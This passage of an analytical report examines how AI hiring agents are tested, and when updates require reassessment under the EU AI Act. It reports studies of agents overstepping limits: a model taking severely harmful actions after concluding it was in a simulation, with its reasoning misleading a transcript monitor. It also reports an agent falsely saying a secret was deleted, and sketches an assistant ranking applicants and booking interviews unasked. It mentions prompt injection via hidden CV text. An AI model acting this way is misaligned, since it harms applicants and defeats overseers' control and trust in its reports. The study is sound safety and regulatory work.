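Anthropic has since built such an exercise, this time with a simulated internet. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Of the newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic advises caution about these rates because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct.

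The original review found break-ins in only six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Many of those runs may never have offered a comparable opportunity. A company could truthfully publish either 82% or one in 23,500, but a customer could not learn from either figure how often the behaviour will occur in their own work. If a fault occurred once in 23,500 runs, the software company would have only about a one-in-five chance of seeing it in its 5,000 test applications.

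Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs and so too small to rely on. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

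Anthropic concludes that nobody yet knows how to build alignment tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and METR will have access to transcripts and employees.

### What carries over to an assessed product

None of these models was a high-risk product that had passed a conformity assessment. They had instructions to hack and ran without their normal safeguards, some of which would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a recruitment agent will misbehave.

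The failed assumption is more relevant. The safety of the tests depended on a false statement about the agent's surroundings, and a technical file contains many statements about an agent's surroundings. The software company might write that its agent can only read the personnel database, or that emails in the test system never reach real people. Under internal control, an assessor could accept both claims from the documents. Trying to change a personnel record from inside the test system would take a few minutes and provide better evidence for the first claim.

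Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A provider that monitors a hiring agent after the sale should therefore check the agent's actions separately from its explanation of them.

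### When the same task has different results

Random variation is easier to study because researchers can run a task again. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary computer programs. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. A single test could therefore have given either result on roughly four tasks in ten.

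With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average success rate was 70.2%, and the agent solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three runs. If every run of every task had had the same independent 70.2% chance of success, the agent would have solved only about 35% of the tasks all three times (0.702³). The failures were therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which testers can find by repeating them. All these models are now several releases old, so success rates have probably improved.

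Some of the apparent randomness came from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to make the criteria for success explicit, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Turning off the randomness in how a model picks its words was less effective. It made two of three smaller models more reliable and the third less reliable. All three still solved some tasks on one run and failed them on another, so a provider can't assume that a technical setting will make its agent repeatable.

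The same study also tested purely cosmetic changes to the screen, which lowered Claude's average success rate from 70.2% to 67.5% and the share of tasks it solved every time from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's drop was smaller and could have been due to chance, and Kimi's results hardly changed.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and measured consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate for that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. It is reasonable for constant failure to score 1, because a provider can find and block a failure that happens every time. Consistency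 was modest for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but varied their order, which the researchers say complicates compliance audits. Changing the order of the recruitment agent's actions is often harmless, so an auditor would need to know which changes affect the applicant.

Most of the models coped well with simulated tool failures and altered data formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. These results seem to conflict with Claude's trouble with cosmetic changes because the two studies measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues compare average success before and after a change. By that measure, Claude would have kept 96% of its performance on OSWorld, and the larger drop in the number of tasks it could solve every time would not have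 shown up.

### Permitted tools in unexpected combinations

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage, long-term memory and unrestricted use of the command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

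In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent owned by someone else and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives and suggested resetting its entire email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice. The agent then reported that the secret was gone, but the reset had only cut the agent off from its email account, and the message was still on the mail provider's server. The agent had permission for every tool it used, and nobody had foreseen that it would use them to replace a missing delete function.

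The recruitment agent faces a similar problem with unreadable scans. Its provider could test for this by withholding the tool a task needs and watching what the agent uses instead. This is feasible when the agent has twelve tools, but nearly hopeless when it has an unrestricted command line, because it can then build new tools.

Shapira and colleagues deliberately did not estimate failure rates. One example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but a test in which twenty people tried to break a system gives little indication of how often it fails for ordinary users. The agents could also rewrite their own memory and operating instructions, so accumulated memory may have contributed to some failures, but the study wasn't designed to isolate that effect.

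### Memory and drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) examines long-term drift in groups of agents that pass work to each other. It reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, and a task success rate of 50.6% for systems that had drifted, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Tests with fewer than 50 turns would catch only a quarter of the cases.

Rath's data come from 847 simulated workflows, and the simulation's own parameters determined which answers counted as correct. The results show what would happen if agents behaved as the model assumes, but whether they do is the point in dispute. The paper's limitations section is misleading because it describes the data as coming from enterprise applications in financial services. Rath's advice to test over hundreds of interactions is sensible, but the 73 and the 50.6% are not measurements of any real agent. A regulator therefore can't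 use them to estimate how common it is for agents to drift in ways that may amount to a substantial modification, which is the problem that concerns Nannini and colleagues.

Anthropic's replays offer better evidence of a related effect, in which accumulated context weakened an instruction within a few steps. Shortly before Mythos 5 took a harmful action, the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action.

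This happened within a single long run, so it isn't drift in the sense of a lasting change between tasks. The recruitment agent is unlikely to change in either way as long as its tasks stay short and it keeps no memory between applicants.

### What a better test before sale could catch

The remedy for random variation is to repeat the test. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a single run as a sample. It recommends discarding runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed test system, before estimating the chance of several successes in a row. An agent that passes a task 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of passing it ten times in a row.

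*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds controlled changes to the test conditions and minimum results for the agent to meet. The tester sets these minimums before the runs begin, much as Article 9 requires. The paper also recommends counting the prohibited actions that an agent attempts and a control blocks. If the recruitment agent tries 50 times to enter a rejection without approval and the database refuses each time, no applicant is harmed, but the assessor learns that the agent repeatedly attempts a prohibited action.

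| Cause | Evidence | Useful test before sale | What the test would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Observed by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues and by Rabanser and colleagues | Repeat each task and report how often every run succeeds | Failures too rare to appear in the number of runs |
| Changed environment | Observed in Anthropic's incidents and, for cosmetic changes, by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Check what the agent can really reach; vary formats and wording | Changes that customers and suppliers make later |
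| Accumulated memory | Observed within single runs by Anthropic; only simulated by Rath | Run tests as long as real tasks, with realistic stored notes | What months of use will put into the memory |
| New combination of permitted tools | Observed by Shapira and colleagues | Withhold an expected tool; examine risky pairs of tools | Harms that need several tools and a coincidence |

A simple check of the connection would have revealed the changed environment in Anthropic's case. Catching the models' biased reasoning before release was harder, because someone first had to think of an impossible task in a half-realistic setting. Anthropic now tests for this, but the next failure may appear only in a different setting. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also recommend repeating the tests later, to see whether an agent has become less reliable as the world around it has changed.

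### What developers disclose about their tests

A company that builds on someone else's agent or model would benefit from seeing that developer's test results, but will often find none. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents up to 31 December 2025. For 25 of them, the developers had disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the index found no information on third-party testing. Only four had a system card (a published report on a system's capabilities and risks) specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty, and the share of empty entries was highest, at 66%, for agents that automate business workflows.

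These figures measure disclosure, and a developer may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies provided substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as recruitment, and it is almost a year old.

The Act wouldn't necessarily fill these gaps for the public, because a provider must show technical documentation to authorities on request but doesn't have to publish it. The gaps matter most to a provider like the software company, which must judge a language model it didn't build. A safety report on the model alone is a weak substitute for a test of the agent, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Even full disclosure has limits. Claude Code was the only agent in the index with information in all eight safety fields,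 and it comes from Anthropic, whose own audits missed the behaviour behind the four incidents.

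## When a change to a hiring system requires a new assessment

Even a good test before sale covers only one version of an agent. The software company will keep updating its recruitment agent, and its customers will find new uses for it. Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. A provider that counts too few changes as substantial sells a system that nobody has assessed in its present form, while one that counts too many has to repeat the assessment for every bug fix and may put off the fixes.

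### What makes a modification substantial

Article 3(23) sets three conditions:

- The AI system changes after it has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects compliance with the essential requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

"Affects" is broader than "worsens", so an update that makes the agent more accurate could count too. Recital 128, which explains the rule, is broader still. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Taken literally, Recital 128 would make the agent a new product whenever the company switched its servers to another operating system. *Update Opacity*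 (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) offers a more workable reading, in which the provider must record such upgrades but needs a new assessment only if they turn out to affect compliance.

The concept of substantial modification comes from product-safety law. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding handbook on that law, contains a test for software, which Nannini and colleagues summarise. An update creates a new product when three conditions all hold: it changes the original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk, and someone then makes the modified product available or puts it into service. The AI Act is stricter because it doesn't require the risk to rise, and because Article 43(4) applies even if the modified system stays with its current deployer.

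The Blue Guide lets a manufacturer that needs a new assessment keep its tests and documents for any aspect that the modification doesn't touch, as Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, points out in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). (CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members are regulators and companies.) If the software company replaces its document reader, it could rerun the tests that involve scans and keep most of the rest, but it could keep hardly anything if it replaces the language model.

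Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, as set out in point 2(f) of Annex IV. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed them.

The same test matters for systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules apply. Their grace period ends when they undergo a "significant change", which recital 177 treats as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The test is hard to apply to these systems because they have never had a conformity assessment in which the provider could have foreseen a change. A company that launches an agent in 2027 and replaces the model in 2028 will struggle to argue that it had planned the replacement in the way the Act requires.

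### Six changes to a hiring system

Schnurr applies these rules to a case much like that of the recruitment agent. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs against a defined competency profile. Later, its HR department also uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings from candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be substantial if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. He then describes four smaller changes without deciding whether they are substantial, so the table's answers for those four are inferences from the Act's wording.

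| Change | New assessment? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for internal promotions | Almost certainly | Annex III lists promotion separately from recruitment, so the intended purpose changes |
| The retailer adds video analysis | Very likely | The provider's tests covered neither the function nor the type of data |
| The retailer uses the system for all its job roles | Probably | The provider assessed it for entry-level jobs only |
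| The retailer periodically retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Probably not, within limits | The provider can plan the retraining and set limits on the results |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Usually not | The provider offered these settings and should have assessed their range |
| The provider replaces the underlying model with a newer version | Probably | Accuracy changes significantly, and the provider can rarely assess a future model in advance |

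The retailer makes the first five changes. If one of them is substantial, Article 25 makes the retailer the provider of the modified system, with the duty to have it assessed. The HR department may not realise that switching on a promotion feature has made the retailer a provider. Video analysis may also be illegal, because Article 5 bans most systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace. A feature that scores candidates for enthusiasm may fall under this ban, which a new assessment would not lift.

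The wider job roles are harder to judge. Article 3(23) refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, including its context and conditions, and a competency profile for shelf stackers is of little use in choosing an area manager. One could still argue that hiring a cashier and hiring an area manager are the same purpose, recruitment, and Schnurr considers the law unclear when a purpose expands within a single use listed in Annex III. Extending the system to warehouse packers without a new assessment would be easier to defend, since the criteria and the applicants are much the same.

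Retraining is routine, but it can change how a model's performance differs between demographic groups. The provider could plan for this by specifying which data the retailer may use, which tests the retrained model must pass and how large a gap between groups is acceptable. A model that fails those tests is outside the plan. Recital 128 describes systems "automatically adapting", so the special rule for learning systems may not cover retraining that somebody in HR starts by hand. Ferrario and Hatherley include periodic retraining under that rule. Whether the rule applies makes little practical difference, since Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider planned.

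Changing the scoring weights can change who gets a job, even though the code and training data stay the same. Suppose the interface lets the retailer weight any criterion from 0% to 100%, but the provider tested only the default settings. If the retailer puts 60% on uninterrupted employment, it would lower the ranking of people who took time off to care for children. The provider foresaw that customers would change the weights, but it never assessed this effect. The provider would do better to limit the weights to the range it has tested.

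Replacing the model is the most important case for agents. In Schnurr's example, the newer version significantly affects the system's predictive accuracy. In an agent, a new model also picks tools differently, so much of the evidence about action sequences may no longer hold. Even a small version change can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's impossible hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. That was an improvement, but a provider that relied on tests of the older model would have greatly overestimated the newer model's rate.

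An agent can also change considerably while its model stays the same. Schnurr distinguishes changes to the model, to the surrounding system, to its safeguards and to the organisation that uses it. The software company could give its agent a thirteenth tool, rewrite its instructions or loosen a filter, and the retail chain could stop having recruiters approve rejections. Any of these changes might affect compliance, and the last probably would, because the assessment relied on that approval to satisfy Article 14.

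### Whether a new action sequence changes the system

In all these cases, a person changes something, but nobody changed anything before the run in which the recruitment agent couldn't read forty scans and ranked eleven former employees using their old appraisals. If that sequence of steps was a "change to an AI system", the provider may need a new assessment even though it hasn't changed the product.

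On the simplest reading, the sequence was an output of an unchanged system. The agent had the same model, instructions and tools as the day before, but it received unusual input and produced an unusual output. A calculator doesn't become a new product when someone multiplies two numbers for the first time. If every new sequence counted as a change, an agent that passed tests on 5,000 applications might need another assessment at the next one.

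An agent's memory and tool bindings arguably also count as part of the system. A tool binding links a tool's name to the actual service, data and permissions behind it. Nannini and colleagues argue that providers must treat this runtime state as part of the architecture, and recital 128 lists a change of software architecture among the changes that call for a new assessment. Suppose the company gives its agent a memory. After three months, the agent has noted that one store manager keeps turning down people with career gaps, and it stops inviting such people to that store. The model and the code have not changed since January, but the memory has lastingly changed the result for an identical application.

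Each reading can be correct in different cases. A sequence that has no effect on later tasks is an output. If it leaves a note, a new permission or a rewritten instruction that affects later tasks, the system has changed, and the provider must check whether the change was foreseen and whether it affects compliance. The recruitment agent as sold keeps no memory between applicants, so its unusual run was an output.

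The run may still be evidence that the agent never met the requirements on risk management or accuracy, in which case Article 20 obliges the provider to correct or withdraw the agent. This duty is arguably a better remedy than a new assessment, because it applies immediately and doesn't depend on what the provider foresaw.

On the reading that includes memory and tools, it is not always clear who is responsible for a change. Article 3(23) doesn't specify who must make the change, but Article 25 assigns the provider's duties to whoever makes a substantial modification. When an agent rewrites its own memory, no customer has modified anything, and the original provider is the most plausible party to hold responsible because it chose to give the agent a memory. It is less clear who should be responsible when a supplier changes, without notice, the data its tool returns.

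Copies of the agent will also diverge. If twenty retailers use it with memory switched on, one declaration of conformity will soon cover twenty rather different agents. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) observes that the Act has no criterion for when two stand-alone high-risk systems count as the same. If an authority finds discrimination in one retailer's copy, it may therefore be unclear whether the other nineteen need correcting.

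Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same as long as its function, its requirements for working properly and how well it meets them stay the same. This is attractive for agents because the order of tool calls then matters only if it changes the results. But it works only if the provider measures the right results. In one of Ferrario's examples, a hospital's triage system keeps its overall accuracy through a month of nightly retraining, but its explanations become useless to doctors. The provider insists that it is the same system, and many of the clinicians disagree.

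### Anticipated behaviour, continued learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues divide behaviour that varies after sale into three kinds:

- *Anticipated adaptation* includes choosing tools from a documented catalogue, using information from earlier in the same session and retrieving documents. It is not a substantial modification if the initial assessment covered it.
- *Continued learning* changes the model itself, for example by updating its weights on data from users. It may be a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee and test it.
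- *Emergent drift* includes new patterns of tool use that the provider did not anticipate, memory that gradually shifts what the agent does, a scope that grows as the agent combines its tools, and strategies for evading oversight.

The division is useful for continued learning, where engineers can establish whether the weights have changed. It is less useful for the recruitment agent's odd run, in which the agent used a documented tool in an unexpected way. That run could count as either anticipated adaptation or drift, because the difference depends largely on what the provider anticipated, which is usually the point in dispute. Persistent memory does not have to count as drift either. If a provider planned for it, limited what the agent may store and tested the agent with a full memory, there would be a good case for treating the resulting changes as pre-determined.

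Drift also fits poorly with product law because it happens gradually and has no specific date. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The Blue Guide's test assumes a separate event, such as a firmware update, but an agent's memory may shift a little every day. If the agent in June is a different product from the one in January, nobody can say on which day the retailer began using an unassessed system. Nannini and colleagues also find it unclear whether a product that changes in place has been "made available" again, though Article 43(4) largely settles that point for AI systems.

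The conclusion that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently go on the EU market rests on the argument that a provider must be able to show that its agent stays within the behaviour it assessed, and to notice when it doesn't. On that argument, a provider that can't do both fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring.

Nannini and colleagues describe the essential requirements as "already binding", but this is wrong for hiring systems, whose providers don't have to meet them until 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act's high-risk rules don't stop a company from selling a recruitment agent whose drift nobody can trace, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. The grace period may exempt some of these agents for longer.

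From December 2027 the conclusion will be much stronger, mainly because Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A provider whose logs can't show a lasting change in what its agent does would have trouble meeting that requirement, however the other articles are interpreted. The provider also couldn't use a lack of observed drift as a defense if it had built the agent in a way that made drift impossible to detect.

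The conclusion is sound if "untraceable" refers only to drift large enough to affect compliance, but far too strict if it refers to any drift at all. No provider can trace every small drift, even in conventional hiring software. Suppose the recruitment agent normally invites 30% of applicants, and the rate permanently falls to 28%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with an ordinary statistical test, the company needs about 4,100 applications, which takes 14 weeks at 300 a week. If the fall affects only a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, collecting enough applications takes more than two and a half years, unless the company can combine data from several customers.

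Nannini and colleagues go further in a footnote, writing that a provider can meet the conditions only with infrastructure that assigns every proposed action to a set level of oversight and records the responsible person's decision and reasons. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, which hardly means recording human deliberation before each look-up in a travel-time calculator. In another footnote, they warn that validated methods for evaluating drift among several cooperating agents barely exist. That is a good reason to be cautious about such systems, but a weaker one for a single agent with twelve tools and no memory. The company can avoid most of the problem by leaving the memory out, and reduce the rest by keeping versioned records of the agent's state.

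### The reward for foreseeing everything

A change that the provider foresaw in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. The wider the range of changes the provider foresees, the fewer later changes can count as substantial. Schnurr notes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the assessment's scope.

The software company could write in its file that the supplier may update the language model from time to time and that the agent may combine its tools in any order. In the everyday sense of the word, the company has then perhaps "foreseen" every future model and all 62 billion sequences. A stricter competitor might write that it will install a new model only if the agent passes the same 5,000 test applications, with a difference of no more than two percentage points between groups. The first company's file leaves it more freedom and takes almost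 no effort to write.

For systems that learn, Article 43(4) requires changes to be pre-determined and documented, while the test in Article 3(23) is only whether a change was "foreseen or planned". Read literally, these provisions could let a company that replaces its model by hand describe the change more vaguely than a company whose system learns by itself. It is unlikely that anyone intended this difference.

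A conformity assessment has to demonstrate compliance, so a better reading is that a provider has foreseen a change *in that assessment* only if it showed that the system would still meet the requirements afterwards. The vague sentence about model updates then covers nothing, and foreseeing more changes means doing more tests. The stricter competitor can't describe the future model, but it has a reasonable case because it has described how it will decide whether to use that model. US regulators accept a comparable approach for medical devices. It is uncertain whether EU authorities will accept a procedure in place of a description, and testing on a fixed set of 5,000 applications would not reveal every new behaviour of a new model.

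Under this reading, claiming to have foreseen a wide range of changes is burdensome only if someone checks the claim. A hiring system goes through internal control, so the company itself assesses what it foresaw, and it benefits from a generous view. An authority might not look at the file until after a complaint.

A provider may have an incentive to define a system's intended purpose narrowly, because it then has less to test, and a customer that goes beyond that purpose may become the provider of a modified system. For example, a software company could state the purpose as hiring "checkout staff in supermarkets", sell its hiring agent to a chain that also hires bakers and drivers, and leave the chain with the duty to reassess. The company's sales material also counts towards the intended purpose, which would limit this tactic.

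Small changes can also add up without triggering a new assessment. For example, the company might update its system every month and treat an update as substantial only if it widens the difference in invitation rates between two groups by more than one percentage point. If each update widens the difference by 0.4 points, none counts as substantial, but the difference grows by 4.8 points in a year.

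Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. He proposes this as a safeguard alongside a permissive rule under which routine changes would not need a new assessment, and says the EU should weigh it against the extra work for providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a permissive rule, were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series that included his paper. The argument for such a rule is still reasonable, since a company that fears a new assessment may delay an update that reduces bias. But a new conformity assessment is less of a burden than it sounds for a provider that assesses itself and can reuse its unaffected tests.

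The periodic check is a good idea and arguably already follows from the law. Article 3(23) refers to the *initial* conformity assessment, so a provider should compare each update with the version it first assessed, not with last month's. The company in the example would then notice the problem at the third update, when the difference reaches 1.2 points. A scheduled check would add a date on which somebody has to make the comparison. This date matters most for hiring systems, because their self-assessments never expire. Schnurr doesn't specify how often the check should happen or who should do it. He also discusses only updates, but a check on an agent should include its accumulated memory and any changes suppliers have made to its tools.

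Ferrario and Hatherley describe a way to set the terms of the comparison in advance. The provider chooses what to measure and divides the results into levels. In their simplest toy example, which measures only accuracy, the boundaries are at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.97 to 0.91 leaves the system on the highest level, while a fall to 0.89 takes it down one level and triggers a review. Because the boundaries don't move with each update, small losses that keep accumulating will eventually cross one, though this can take quite a while. For a hiring system, the hard part is preventing an assessor with an interest in the outcome from setting the boundaries too generously.

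Ferrario and Hatherley also point out that changes that need no new assessment can still affect users. After a planned update, the agent might propose rejecting a CV that it would previously have proposed inviting to interview, and the recruiter may not know why. A recruiter who spent a year learning when to trust the agent would be relying on experience with an earlier version. They therefore propose telling users about an update when it is large enough to matter for their work, even if the assessment remains legally valid. This seems well worth doing when the agent's main safeguard is a recruiter's approval.

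### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission is supposed to issue guidelines on how substantial modification works in practice. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that it has published them. Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems came out in May, but *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that they cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on compliance obligations is to follow. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* says that the Commission should have measures to support compliance in place "in due time", which is not a specific deadline.

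Schnurr wants the guidelines to combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and don't count, in language that engineers can use. The criteria would include new functions that create or increase risks, and significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. The word "significant" would exclude many small changes that literally "affect" compliance.

The nearest existing model is the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of hardware and software products. That law's definition of substantial modification is similar and covers a change after market entry that affects compliance with the law's cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose. Unlike the AI Act's definition, it has no exception for changes the manufacturer foresaw. The Commission reintroduced foresight in its draft guidance, which considers whether a software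 update creates new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. According to Schnurr, the factors include whether the update opens new routes for an attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks the manufacturer had already identified. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the draft, each case needs its own assessment, and whoever makes or commissions a substantial change becomes the manufacturer.

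The Commission published the final guidance on 27 July 2026. Its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, lists substantial modification among the topics and mentions 67 practical examples. The guidance is not binding. The Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring systems. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the changes from the draft in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), saying they reduce the risk that routine security fixes create disproportionate burdens.

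The approach would suit the AI Act because it is based on what an update does to each known risk and includes examples of updates that are and aren't substantial modifications. But the answers for cybersecurity won't always hold under the AI Act. Suppose the software company adds a filter that removes hidden text from CVs, to stop applicants from slipping instructions to the agent. For cybersecurity, this is a routine fix that lowers a known risk. But if the filter also deletes ordinary text from CVs made with a screen reader's template, blind applicants will start to score lower, and the same fix could be a substantial modification under the AI Act. As Nannini and colleagues note, an agent sold purely as a web service may not fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, in which case the company has only the AI Act's definition to go by.

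## A general assistant that starts screening applicants, and who becomes its provider

Many employers already pay for a general assistant that writes emails, reads documents and searches files for every department, and someone in HR will eventually use it to screen CVs. Such an assistant is a *general-purpose AI system*, meaning one built on a general-purpose AI model and able to serve many purposes. If its supplier treated it as an ordinary office tool, nobody has put it through a conformity assessment. Article 25 of the Act determines whether the employer must now carry one out.

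### Three ways to become a provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- *It rebrands a high-risk system.* For example, the retail chain puts its own name on the software company's recruitment agent and offers it to franchisees. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- *It substantially modifies a high-risk system*, which remains high-risk. The chain does this if it switches on a promotion feature that the software company never assessed.
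- *It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.* This third route, Article 25(1)(c), expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

The new provider takes on every duty that the software company has for its recruitment agent, including technical documentation, internal control, registration in the EU database and monitoring after the sale. A supermarket chain in this position would have to describe the general logic of a language model that it has used only through a chat window.

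Article 25(2) is meant to help the new provider by requiring the original one to cooperate closely with it, even though the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system. The original provider must supply the necessary information, technical access and other assistance that the new provider can reasonably expect, especially for the conformity assessment. But it may not have all the information itself. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI.

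The original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Schnurr's other paper for CERRE, on evolving AI systems, lists questions this exception leaves open, including where the restriction must appear and whether the provider must also block the forbidden uses technically. Schnurr also finds no direct duty on the new provider to tell the original one about the change, so the original provider could owe assistance to hundreds of customers without knowing who they are.

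### Four uses of the same assistant

The following cases assume that the supplier has excluded hiring from the assistant's intended purpose. In the first, adapted from Schnurr, the retail chain builds a CV-ranking tool on top of the assistant. The tool sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs with a fixed prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes a provider under Article 25(1)(c) because the assistant now serves a purpose listed in Annex III, even though it hasn't changed technically. That seems right, though one could object that a company that develops a hiring tool and puts it into service under its own name already meets the ordinary definition of a provider. Which provision makes the company a provider matters mainly because the supplier's duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) arises only if Article 25(1) applies.

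In the second case, the chain gives the assistant to all its employees. Recruiters still rank applicants by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise each CV. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, provide some help but are not binding. The consultation on them ran until 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the final version has not appeared.

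For job applications, the European Commission distinguishes between description and evaluation. Converting file formats, or sorting degrees into standard categories without weighting them, is only preparation. Suitability scores are high-risk, as are competence profiles that affect who gets shortlisted. A summary can describe or evaluate. "No employment listed from 2019 to 2022" describes a CV, while "unexplained three-year gap" begins to evaluate the applicant. A summary can also do harm without containing any judgement, for instance by leaving out a forklift licence that the job requires. Calling this use summarising is therefore not enough to classify it.

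In the third case, recruiters ask the assistant to compare candidates. The Commission reads "evaluate candidates" broadly, so an output qualifies if it appreciably influences the decision, for example by giving some applicants priority. This applies even if the recruiter makes the final decision, because in the Commission's view human involvement can't change what a system is for. "Which three of these twelve fit best?" is therefore a request for a high-risk evaluation. A table of licences and years of experience is closer to description, at least if the recruiter chose the columns, because an assistant that chooses them also decides which qualifications count.

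But a high-risk use doesn't necessarily mean that the chain has *changed the intended purpose*. The provider defines that purpose in its documents and sales material, so on a strict reading, a recruiter's question can't change it and is merely misuse of an office tool. Article 25(1)(c) would then almost never apply to a deployer that simply uses a system, even though the article covers deployers. Under a more workable reading, the test would be whether the organisation has decided on this use, for example by instructing recruiters in an HR manual to compare candidates this way, or by saving and sharing a prompt within the department.

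Schnurr's paper on the value chain is firmer, and treats deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk area as a likely change of purpose. This is reasonable when a department regularly uses an assistant to screen applicants, but harsh when one recruiter asks it a single question. The CERRE paper on evolving systems warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's risk-based approach. One of its examples is a university where teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand.

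In the fourth case, the supplier has added planning and tool use to the assistant, and the chain has connected it to email, calendars and shared files. A regional manager tells it to get the new store in Ghent ready to open on 1 March. The assistant works through deliveries, permits and shift plans, and notices that six positions are vacant. Nobody has asked it about applicants, but it finds 140 applications in a shared mailbox, ranks them and invites the top twelve to interviews. The manager sees the twelve appointments in the calendar but not the ranking.

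| What happens | Who decides to use the assistant for hiring | Is the use high-risk? | Does the chain become the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain builds a CV-ranking tool | Management | Yes | Yes |
| Recruiters ask for summaries | Individual recruiters | Only if the summaries evaluate applicants | Probably not |
| Recruiters ask for comparisons | Individual recruiters, perhaps following HR policy | Usually | Probably, once this is an organised practice |
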